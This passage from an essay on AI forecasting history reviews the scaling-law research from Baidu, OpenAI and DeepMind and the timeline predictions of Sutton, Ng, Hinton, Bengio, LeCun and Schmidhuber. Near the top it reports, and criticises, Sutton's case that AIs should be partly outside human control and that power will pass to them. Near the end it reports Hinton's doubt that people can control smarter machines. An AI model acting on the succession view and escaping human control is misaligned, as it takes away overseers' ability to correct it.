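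Sutton's own forecast could settle the matter. He told his Singapore audience that people would one day see language models as a "momentary fixation". For that to come true, a system that learns mainly from its own experience has to overtake them across a wide range of tasks, including language, and none had done so by October 2026.

### Enslavement and succession

Sutton agrees with AI risk thinkers that machines will probably surpass people, but disagrees about what people should do then. In 2015 he gave human-level AI a 90% chance of eventually arriving. He thought no one could forbid or control it, because the economic incentives were too strong and the developers too numerous. He then told the Puerto Rico audience that many of them were trying to "make slavery work". He defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not for force. He argued that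 slavery is wrong, and that it makes enemies, so people who build superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries.

His alternative was to share power with AIs, some of which would be outside human control and would compete and cooperate with people as people do with each other. Societies would need legal, political and cultural arrangements to make this go well, and "conventional humans" would inevitably matter less. He advised his listeners to lose their sense of entitlement and to include AIs in their circle of empathy. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a conference in Toronto in 2023, he exempted systems such as self-driving cars from this.

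By Sutton's own definition, a machine that wants to help people isn't a slave, because it is not working against its will. Many alignment researchers hope to build such a machine. Sutton told Patel that the reward in reinforcement learning is arbitrary, and that designers can set it to winning at chess or anything else. If so, designers could at least try to build machines that care about people. They may fail, and a machine that only appeared to share human aims would be dangerous, but that is a reason to work more on the problem. His slavery objection is stronger against developers who would build a machine whose aims conflict with people's and rely on restraining it.

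By 2025 he had turned the prediction into a four-step argument for succession, which he gave to Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

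Sutton concluded that power will inevitably pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. AI risk thinkers could accept every step of his argument, and many would regard the conclusion as the reason for alarm. Sutton admitted that the outcome could be good or bad, but encouraged people to see it positively, as a change from a universe in which living things copy themselves without understanding how they work to one in which intelligent beings design their successors. He said people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship is little reassurance, since Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand them the future.

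Sutton's confidence also rests on cooperation, which he calls the source of all that is good in the world. He thinks that AIs, like people, will cooperate if they grow up in conditions that make it rational. But people cooperate partly because nobody is powerful enough to do without the others, and by his fourth step the machines eventually will be. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued at the Toronto conference that there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, but humans have driven many other species to extinction.

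In recent speeches he has put more weight on the motives of people worried about AI. He told BetaKit in March 2025 that "the doomers are out of line", and that he feared AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said in September that people and organisations who benefit from the fear were stoking it. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a speech in which he grouped together calls to pause AI, align it with human goals and limit its computing power, and compared them with attempts to control what people may say. He argued for decentralised cooperation instead. He also told the Bulgarian news agency BTA that it was too early to regulate artificial general intelligence (*2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton*, 2025). He may be right that some warnings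 serve someone's interests, but this doesn't show that the warnings are false.

Sutton therefore considered the danger when he made his forecast, discussed it with the people who feared it, and rejected their conclusion. Part of that disagreement is about values, because Sutton, like Moravec, thinks succession can be good even if people end up with less power. He gave Patel one condition, that any change should be voluntary, but didn't explain how people could refuse a succession he considers inevitable.

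## Engineers at Google and Baidu who bet on scale

In the decade before Sutton wrote his essay on the history of AI, engineers at large internet companies began to measure how much their own systems improved when they added data and computing power. Moravec and Kurzweil had extended a trend in the price of hardware and assumed that abilities would follow. The engineers tested that assumption on tasks such as recognising speech and predicting the next word, and by 2017 they could express the improvement as a formula.

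### More data, then more machines

Three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), made an early case for scale in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a title borrowed from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner about why simple formulas explain so much of physics. They thought researchers on human language should stop looking for such formulas. They had learned from speech recognition and machine translation that memorising examples works well when there are enough of them. On Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) summed up the argument by urging researchers to embrace complexity and use data as "the best ally we have". The three closed their paper by advising researchers to "follow the data" and learn from unlabelled examples, because these are far more plentiful than labelled ones (quoted in jvangael, 2009).

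Learning from more data takes more computation, which soon became the obstacle. Earlier networks trained on unlabelled pictures had mostly learned to detect simple features such as edges. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), a team at Google and Stanford University suspected that this was partly because researchers shrank their networks and data sets to keep training times practical. The team instead trained a network for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network learned to detect whole objects, including human faces and cats, without labelled examples. What it learned also led to much better results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described Google's software for spreading the training of one network over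 thousands of machines.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who helped start the Google Brain research team, worked on both papers. Few laboratories had access to 1,000 machines, so he and his Stanford colleagues looked for a cheaper way to train large networks. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, used fast network connections to link ordinary servers containing graphics cards. They trained networks with a billion parameters on three machines in a couple of days, and showed that sixteen machines could handle more than 11 billion. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) pointed out that this opened the research to institutions with less money. The savings came from graphics chips, which later brought Moravec's target within reach of a home computer.

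### Baidu's learning curves

Ng moved to the Chinese search company Baidu as chief scientist. In December 2017, after he had left, nine researchers there published the most thorough measurement of the effects of scale up to that time, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017). The paper began from three ways of improving a system: a better network design, more training data or more computation. New designs depend on insights that nobody can schedule, so the researchers wanted to know how much a company could rely on more data and computation.

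For each task they took one of the best existing networks and divided its training data into portions, starting with as little as 0.01% of the data and roughly doubling the size each time. They searched for the network size that did best on each portion and tested every network on the same held-back examples. The work took about 50 years of graphics processor time.

On every task the error followed a power law:

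ε(m) = α × m^β

Here ε is the error on new examples, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the error by 10^β, whatever the starting point. Suppose a speech system gets 10% of characters wrong after training on 1,000 hours of recordings. The exponent for speech was −0.299, and 10^−0.299 is about 0.50, so 10,000 hours should cut the error to about 5%, and 100,000 hours to about 2.5%.

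The table gives the exponents that Hestness and colleagues fitted, with the same arithmetic applied to each.

| Task | Training data | Measure of error | Exponent β | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 1 to 800 images for each of 1,000 classes | wrong labels | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
| Recognising speech | up to 11,940 hours | wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
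| Translating German into English | up to 130 million tokens | wrong tokens | −0.128 | 26% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 0.01% to 4% of a billion-word collection | cross-entropy | −0.094 | 19% | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | 0.1% to 40% of the same collection | cross-entropy | −0.066 | 14% | 36,000 times |

Cross-entropy measures how poorly a network predicts, and it rises as the network gives a lower probability to what actually came next. It is on a different scale from an error percentage, so the bottom two rows compare only loosely with the others. The last column in those rows is also hypothetical, because text can't be predicted perfectly and so cross-entropy can't reach zero.

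Theory at the time had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which implied much faster improvement than real systems showed. Changes in network design moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope almost unchanged. Two quite different networks for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, and so did two for speech. A better design therefore had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount, as in Sutton's argument about hand-built chess knowledge, and Hestness and colleagues had found no design that made the error fall faster as the data grew.

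They also described where the law fails. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the image networks did little better than chance. With enough data, the researchers expected the error to reach a floor that more data could not lower, because some examples are mislabeled and some outcomes are random. They reached such a floor only on toy problems.

### Planning compute from a curve

Hestness and colleagues wanted companies to use the curves for planning. The best network size also followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.69 for predicting words, so ten times the data needed a network about five times as large. If compute grows in proportion to both, this takes about 50 times the compute and lowers the loss by 14%. If price-performance doubles every eighteen months, a buyer with a fixed budget would wait more than eight years for that much compute. A company can work this out before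 it spends anything, and then decide whether the better product is worth the money.

A team trying to lower error can be held back by too little data, slow computers, or the floor below which error cannot fall, and each calls for a different response. Hestness and colleagues were limited mostly by their computers. They ran out of memory on their graphics processors when training the largest networks, and their longest runs took six weeks. They suggested trying new designs on small data sets first, since the relative gain should carry over to large ones, provided the small set is already big enough for the power law to apply. Chip designers could use the curves to see which applications would gain most from faster hardware, and to judge whether a faster but less precise chip would recover the lost accuracy by letting engineers train on more data.

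This advice rests on the claim by Hestness and colleagues that each new generation of faster hardware could bring a predictable improvement in accuracy. The claim is about training compute, which Moravec and Kurzweil had left out.

### OpenAI's laws of 2020 and their correction

Two years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the same kind of regularity at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had earlier worked at Baidu, was one of them. They studied only language and used the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017. Their networks ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Baidu's curves had related error to data. Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate laws for data (D), parameters (N) and training compute (C), each of which applies when the other two are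 not holding the model back:

- loss ∝ D^−0.095, so ten times the data cuts the loss by 20%
- loss ∝ N^−0.076, so ten times the parameters cut it by 16%
- loss ∝ C^−0.050, so ten times the compute, well spent, cuts it by 11%

These exponents are as small as Baidu's for language. Kaplan and colleagues also agreed with Baidu that the details of a network's shape hardly matter next to its size, but they differed on how to use more compute. They noted that in Baidu's results the data needed grew faster than the network's size, while in theirs it grew more slowly. They advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger network, writing that "Big models may be more important than big data." *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces very large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 to this advice.

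The advice was wrong about data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at Google's DeepMind and found that parameters and training tokens should grow at the same rate as compute grows. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. The table shows what each result implies for a developer whose compute grows tenfold.

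| Result | Growth of the network | Growth of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, predicting words | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

The first row is only a rough guide, because Hestness and colleagues looked for the best network for a given amount of data and did not study how to divide a fixed budget. It is still closer to the 2022 result than OpenAI's is.

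*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the 2022 law as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss that Baidu's researchers had expected, and the other two terms are the loss from having too small a network and too little data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with fixed compute, a network twice the size gets half the data. Because a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of data to parameters hardly changes with compute and is about 20 tokens per parameter. With exponents of about 0.35, ten times the data cuts the data term by more than half. Language models looked so hard to improve in 2017 and 2020 partly because the earlier fits had no separate term for irreducible loss.

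*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other researchers have reproduced the equal-growth result. But *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions against treating the exponents as universal constants, because they depend on the model and the method of measurement. Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

### Lower error, without a date

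The scaling papers forecast how much error on a given task will fall if a company multiplies its data and compute by a given amount. None of them predicts when AI will match people in general. Hestness and colleagues mention human performance only as a rough guide to the lowest error a network might reach. They reasoned that if people still do better than a network, engineers can probably improve it.

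These narrower claims have held up better than most in this field. The loss kept falling predictably through several more orders of magnitude of compute, though later researchers revised the exponents and the advice about data. Kaplan and colleagues also recognized the method's main weakness, that a smooth fall in loss can hide sudden changes in what a system can do. Anyone who ranked the tasks in Baidu's 2017 results by exponent would have expected the big gains in speech and images, with language far behind. But predicting the next word turned out to be the task that gave machines abilities they had never been specifically trained for, such as writing programs. The curve predicted how much the loss would fall, but researchers had to build the larger models to find out what they could do.

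Cross-entropy is still in use, in the form of its exponential, perplexity. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed it as a way to pace AI development.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Ng expected a great deal from scale and very little danger. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* carries the text of an interview, listed by Robohub (2015) on 27 February 2015, in which a journalist asked him to extend the progress of AI and of Moore's law forty years ahead and say whether he foresaw sentient machines. Ng replied that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". He said translation programs had processed almost every text that exists in both English and Chinese, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse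 than people. He took this as evidence that people learn in a very different way.

Ng had therefore heard the compute-centric forecast and rejected it. He was right that machines need far more text than people do. But his example no longer holds. The programs had used up the paired translations, which are a small part of all text, and language models that learn from text of every kind now translate well. One could count the transformer as the new idea he asked for, but engineers still train it by broadly the same method of gradual adjustment that they used for the networks of 2012.

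In the same interview he compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might become serious in hundreds of years but that nobody can usefully tackle now. He thought malicious AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. On 9 March 2016 he told a conference, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He repeated the comparison in March 2017 and said that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017).

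The Mars argument works if human-level AI is centuries away, because work on its dangers can then wait, but it fails if human-level AI may be only years away. Ng has not adopted an early date, and The Hans India's *Andrew Ng* reported him saying in 2025 that AGI "has been overhyped". He also told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century. Constantin (2026) recalled that estimate in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, when Ng described the warnings that way on Bloomberg TV in September 2026.

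His reasons have shifted, however. In 2015 he thought there was nothing productive to do, but NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reported in October that he saw "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems" and called the attack on Hugging Face a set of engineering problems. He now compares AI with aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Like Kurzweil's reliance on trial and correction, this approach works only if people survive the failures.

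Ng has changed his mind about jobs too. In 2015 he expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had. In October 2026 he said that businesses had exaggerated job losses to look powerful, and that AI "just doesn't work that well yet", according to NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*.

He also attributes the warnings about extinction to business motives, saying that companies spread fear to win publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block free competing models. Some companies may well gain in these ways. But the wave of alarm in September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives, which is hard to explain as publicity for either company. Constantin, whose outlet investigated the posts that followed, reported that it had found people imitating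 one another and no sign of a coordinated campaign.

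## What the pioneers of deep learning expected

The networks that Ng and his colleagues scaled up had existed for decades. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun kept working on them while most of the field considered them a dead end, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award for it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, has a similar claim to credit. In 1997 he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that can remember earlier parts of a sequence. Google later used it to recognise speech and translate text. All four correctly expected networks to learn from data what programmers could not write down. They were much less accurate about when machines would match people, and only Schmidhuber calculated his date from the price of computing.

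### Neural networks before 2012

Hinton has worked on neural networks since 1972, when he became a graduate student in Edinburgh. He told the University of Edinburgh that for a long time "they didn't work very well". In *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford's book of interviews with 23 leading figures in AI, Hinton said that almost everyone in AI in the 1970s thought studying neural networks to understand intelligence was like studying transistors. His own adviser wanted him to work on something else.

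In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Its supporters thought that networks would learn many layers of features and do amazing things, and Hinton admitted to Ford that they probably oversold it. They had great trouble training more than a few layers. By the early 1990s simpler statistical methods did better on small data sets, even at reading handwritten digits, which had been backpropagation's showpiece.

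Bengio told Ford that very few groups still worked on neural networks by the late 1990s, and that he had a strong intuition that the field was abandoning something important. He thought networks could represent complicated things compactly by combining many simpler parts. This led him to train networks to predict the next word in a text, representing each word by a learned set of numbers. The idea didn't catch on then, but today's language models descend from it. In their 2007 chapter *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun argued that the shallow methods then in fashion could not learn the complicated functions that AI would need. According to Hinton, reviewers rejected some of LeCun's computer vision papers even when his systems beat the best alternatives, because they thought his approach was the wrong way to do vision.

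These bold claims predicted which method would win, but not when. Success came in 2009, when two of Hinton's students used deep learning to build a better speech recogniser, and in 2012, when two others entered the ImageNet competition and made little more than half as many errors as the best rival systems. Within two years nearly everyone working on object recognition had switched to deep learning.

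Some new ideas helped, including a simpler artificial neuron that made deep networks much easier to train, but the core of the method was old. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and is also an AI risk thinker, told Ford it was somewhat surprising that the field already had the right tools decades earlier and hadn't used them properly. Hinton has often said that the labelled data sets of the 1980s were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow.

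Anyone who had known in 1986 how far short the computers fell could have forecast roughly the right date with simple arithmetic. A millionfold improvement is twenty doublings, which take 30 years at eighteen months each. Counting from 1986, that gives 2016, four years after the ImageNet result. But nobody knew the size of the shortfall in 1986, and Hinton worked it out only after the networks had succeeded.

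### Hinton: common sense by 2025, AI no sooner than 2070

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between him and Hinton at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton said he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and was "in the camp that is hopeless".

Hinton, the leading figure in deep learning, predicted much faster progress in the press than this remark suggests. The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported that he expected computers to develop "common sense" within a decade. He thought this would come from "thought vectors", which represent whole thoughts as lists of numbers, extending a method used for words. Android Authority (2015) repeated his claim that Google was close to algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and "even flirtation". Both articles appeared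 in May 2015, the month of the Royal Society conference, so Hinton made the two forecasts at most a few weeks apart.

Machines could talk sensibly in 2025 and still be 45 years from matching a person if conversation and common sense are a small part of human-level AI, as Hinton seems to have thought. He told Ford three years later that networks would improve unevenly, becoming much better than people at some things, such as interpreting medical images, while remaining much worse at others, such as reasoning about those images. He expected reasoning to come late because it came late in evolution.

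The 2015 forecast about conversation held up well. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by May 2025 chatbots could converse naturally and solve logic problems. The 2070 forecast assumed that reasoning would take much longer, but systems reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad only seven years after he spoke to Ford.

Hinton also gave the figures needed for a forecast based on compute. In an interview from about the beginning of 2017 (Robinson, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*), he said that researchers could train networks with about a billion weights, as many as a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains, and would be able to train a trillion in five years. He estimated that the brain has about a thousand trillion. But he wondered whether the networks' learning rule might be better than the brain's, in which case "maybe a trillion weights is all we will need" to exceed it.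 His prediction about network size was accurate. By January 2021 Google researchers had trained a network with 1.6 trillion weights, although it used only a small share of them for each word.

Combining the two halves, which Hinton didn't do, implies that machines might exceed the brain by about 2022. In the same interview he said it might be "a very long time" before computers understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people, and quite a long time before anyone needed to worry about machines taking over.

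In 2018, Ford pressed Hinton to say when general AI would arrive. Hinton disliked the question, because he didn't expect a single general-purpose machine like a robot from *Star Trek*. When Ford asked instead about a two-hour Turing test, Hinton thought there was a reasonable probability that a machine would pass "in somewhere between 10 and 100 years", and a very small probability that one would pass before the end of the next decade. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor uses two-hour conversations and expires in 2029, so Hinton evidently thought Kurzweil would lose. Hinton's range, 2028 to 2118, is too wide to be much of a forecast, but it honestly reflects his uncertainty.

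University of Toronto Magazine's *Getting Smarter* describes Geoffrey Hinton as confident that nothing prevents people from building truly intelligent machines. In November 2020 he told MIT Technology Review that deep learning would be able to do everything, according to Slashdot's headline for the interview, though he expected this to take more conceptual breakthroughs.

Geoffrey Hinton shortened his forecast in early 2023. Astral Codex Ten quoted him saying that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and that he now thought it might take "20 years or less". After he resigned from Google that May, Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reported that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away" and no longer did. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* lists his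 2023 estimate as 5 to 20 years, with low confidence. In an April 2025 CBS interview reported by PPC Land, he estimated 4 to 19 years, with "a good chance" of 10 or less.

| When he spoke | What he was forecasting | The years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | computers with common sense | by 2025 |
| May 2015 | AI, in conversation with Bostrom | 2070 or later |
| 2018 | a machine that passes a two-hour Turing test | 2028 to 2118 |
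| early 2023 | general-purpose AI | perhaps by 2043 |
| later in 2023 | human-level AI or beyond | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | superintelligent AI | 2029 to 2044, with a good chance of 2035 or sooner |

Hinton's large revision came in 2023, when the earliest date he took seriously moved decades closer. The outer years barely changed between the last two rows, although PPC Land called the 2025 estimate a significant acceleration and Hinton said that AI had developed even faster than he had thought.

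He gave a reason he had raised and dropped six years earlier, that a trillion weights might be enough. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections, far fewer than a brain, yet GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might therefore have a much better learning algorithm than people do. Fortune reported the same week that he had told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell, but "soon may be".

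One can doubt the inference. GPT-4 knew more than any person partly because it was trained on far more text than anybody could read, and a learner that needs thousands of times as much data does not obviously have the better algorithm. The comparison does show that a network doesn't need as many connections as a brain to be useful at most kinds of intellectual work, so forecasts that assume machines must first reach the brain's size may give dates that are too late.

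### Bengio: from "useless to guess" to 5 to 20 years

Bengio refused to give Ford a date. "It's useless to guess a date because we have no clue," he said in 2018, though he was sure it would not happen in the next few years. He borrowed LeCun's image of researchers climbing a hill who can't see the hills beyond it until they near the top, and so can't know how many remain.

He thought there were several because machines learned mostly from examples that people had labelled, and failed in situations unlike those they had seen. A person who has never had a car accident can imagine one and decide what to do, because people understand causes. He said machines might lack only training data or computing power, but that many researchers, himself included, thought basic ingredients were missing too. He also doubted that reading alone would teach a computer what words mean, and wanted language tied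 to images, actions or a simulated world.

Bengio later revealed that he had held a rough estimate, although his 2018 answer sounds purely agnostic. After the release of GPT-4, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries" and now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He never published the old estimate as a forecast, but it had allowed him to treat the loss of control over AI as a matter for a later generation.

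Psychologists distinguish quick intuition, or system 1, from slow, deliberate reasoning, or system 2. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked ingredients for system 2. GPT-4 was plainly better at it than its predecessor, and he thought the improvement probably came from more computing power, longer training and more or better data, rather than a fundamental change in design. So the explanation he had set aside in 2018 had turned out to account for much of the gap.

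His second reason was that he had spent over two years developing a new way to train large networks that might close the rest of the gap. When he saw how far scale alone had come, he realised that the remaining work might not take long. He did not conclude that scale was sufficient, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he agreed with an imagined critic that fundamental pieces were still missing. But he replied that enormous sums of money and unexpectedly fast progress made it unsafe to assume that finding them would take decades.

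Baidu's and OpenAI's scaling curves had given Bengio evidence for some of this before ChatGPT, but like most researchers he changed his estimate only when he saw the abilities themselves. He had also been surprised in 2014, when his laboratory got a computer to write captions for photographs. He told Ford that a year earlier he would have said it could not be done in that time.

Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reported in January that he still saw a wide range of possibilities, from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to much slower progress if the technology hits limits nobody has yet seen.

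### LeCun: right about learning without labels

LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, told Ford that human-level AI was certain to come and "might take 50 years, it might take 100 years". He thought the first obstacle was getting machines to learn as babies do. In their first months, babies learn that the world has three dimensions, that a hidden object still exists and that things fall, almost entirely by watching. LeCun wanted machines to do the same through what he called self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, without labels from people.

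He thought neither of the main alternatives could replace this. Learning from labelled examples needed too many labels, and reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, worked for games but needed an impractical number of trials elsewhere. He said a person learns to drive in about 15 hours without crashing, while a car trained by the methods of 2018 would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. In his view, people learn faster because they can predict what will happen when they turn the wheel.

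He guessed that the breakthrough might come in two years and take another 10 to work properly, or might take 10 or 20 years to arrive. Researchers would then see the next obstacle. He thought full human-level AI lay far beyond the first one, so he estimated that it would take 50 or 100 years.

Self-supervised learning was already succeeding when LeCun spoke. In June 2018 OpenAI published the first of its GPT models, and in October Google published BERT, which learned by filling in missing words. Hinton explained in the same book that when a network predicts the next word, the word that actually follows serves as the label, so nobody has to add one. LeCun was therefore right about which kind of learning would matter most, and he saw it earlier and more clearly than most of his colleagues.

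But he expected it to work on video, where it would teach machines physics, and he thought language mattered little. He called it an "epiphenomenon" (a by-product) of intelligence and pointed to orangutans, which he considered almost as clever as people despite having no language. Text turned out to be much easier to learn from, because it comes in discrete units and already contains so much of what people know.

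This led LeCun to make a forecast that soon failed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no language model, however large, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. ChatGPT and its successors answer such questions easily. LeCun can reply that describing a push is different from being able to plan one, and the slow progress of household robots supports this reply, but he had chosen the example as something that text could not teach.

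Yann LeCun's forecast has moved almost as far as Hinton's. In October 2024 TechCrunch reported his view that a system able to do what people do might be about ten years away if researchers built it around a "world model", which predicts the consequences of actions in abstract terms rather than word by word. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 to found a company that develops such models. He still rejected large language models in September 2026, when Alliancy, a French business magazine, quoted him calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

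LeCun's ten-year forecast is bold, since his method has yet to match language models at most intellectual tasks. If language models trained further with rewards get there first, he will have been roughly right about the date but wrong about the method.

### Schmidhuber: ten times cheaper every five years

Like Moravec, Schmidhuber based his forecasts on the falling price of computing. By his rule, computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse completed the first working programmable computer in 1941, which amounts to a factor of 10^15 over 75 years. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so this rate matches the familiar doubling every eighteen months.

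He derived his date in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in 2015. The steps are few:

- The largest LSTM networks of the time had about a billion (10^9) connections.
- The human cortex has about 100 trillion (10^14), which is 100,000 times as many.
- A factor of 100,000 is five tenfold steps, or 25 years.

By about 2040, then, people should have cheap networks the size of the cortex, with electronic connections much faster than biological ones. In April 2017 he told the *Guardian* that machines would overtake people in about 30 years if the trend did not break. That would be around 2047, which is close to the earlier date.

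By the same rule, he expected that 50 years, or ten steps, after a cheap machine matches the raw power of one brain, a cheap machine would match ten billion brains, roughly all of humanity. In a history of AI published in December 2022, he wrote that naively extending the trend would bring cheap computers with a thousand times the raw power of all human brains before the century ends.

Schmidhuber had earlier reached the same year by a much weaker argument. In a 2006 paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he listed great events of the past 40,000 years and found that each interval between them was about half the one before, so that the intervals would shrink to zero in about 2040. He acknowledged that the acceleration may be an illusion, because people may remember recent events in more detail. That is a good objection, and the pattern deserves no weight as evidence. The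 agreement between the two forecasts doesn't strengthen the case for 2040, because the arguments are unrelated.

Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Schmidhuber left out the cost of training. He calculated only when people could afford a network of a certain size. If the training data must grow in proportion to the network, as DeepMind's researchers found in 2022, a network 100,000 times larger needs about 10^10 times the training compute. At fixed spending, that requires ten tenfold increases in compute per dollar instead of five, which would put the date at 2065.

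Two things have had the opposite effect. Companies increased their spending, so networks reached about a trillion connections by the early 2020s, which his rule alone would have predicted for 2030. Those networks could already converse, translate and program with a hundredth as many connections as the cortex, so he probably overestimated the size needed, as Kurzweil did. That error roughly offsets what he left out, which is partly why his forecast looks about as good as any made in 2015 and much better than Hinton's forecast of 2070.

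### Eighteen guesses from 2029 to 2200

Ford asked each of the 23 people he interviewed in what year human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. They included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Ng, Brooks, Kurzweil, Russell, Bostrom and Hassabis, but not Schmidhuber. Eighteen named a year and five declined. Only two let Ford attach their names to their answers, which were the earliest and latest given: 2029 from Kurzweil and 2200 from Brooks.

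| Year given | Number of people |
|---|---|
| before 2030 | 1 |
| 2036 to 2040 | 3 |
| 2068 | 3 |
| 2080 to 2098 | 4 |
| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168 to 2200 | 4 |

The average guess was 2099, or 81 years away. The median was almost as late, about 2093, so a few very late guesses don't explain the late average. Nobody named a year between 2040 and 2068. Ford called the survey very informal and pointed out that larger surveys had produced earlier dates. The guesses are anonymous, so nobody can say which are Hinton's or LeCun's. Bengio's interview suggests that he declined to guess.

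Thirteen of the 18 guesses are a whole number of decades from 2018, and eight are exactly 50, 100 or 150 years away. Calculations seldom produce such round figures. These look like ways of saying "in my grandchildren's time" or "not for a very long time", from people pressed for a number.

The people who built modern AI agreed nearly unanimously that machines would one day match people, but their dates spanned 171 years. Experiments can show that networks improve with size, or that a deep network beats a shallow one, but to predict a year, a researcher also needs to know how far the method has to go and how quickly it will get there. Moravec, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber had a defensible figure for the speed, based on the falling price of computing, and estimated the distance by counting the brain's neurons or connections. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun distrusted that way of measuring the distance,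 with some reason, but had no alternative.

Working in the field didn't help researchers much even with short-term forecasts. The New Yorker reports that Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, said in October 2014 that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote image captions. Poggio responded that the network merely associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, but he conceded that human intelligence might work the same way.

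Specialists notice the real obstacles in front of them, but they are worse at judging which ones a larger network will overcome, because nobody can observe this until the network is built. They can guess too early as well as too late. Hinton and his colleagues guessed too early in the 1980s, when their computers were far slower than they needed.

### Why two of the four became afraid

Hinton doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine long before he became famous for saying so. At the 2015 conference, when a journalist asked him whether people could control an AI, he compared the idea to a child controlling its parents and said there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". He had just told Bostrom that governments would use AI to terrorise people and that he kept working on it because the prospect of discovery was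 "too sweet". In 2018 he still told Ford that nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats. In 2023 he still thought the problem of control was insoluble, but he now thought it was perhaps five years off instead of distant.

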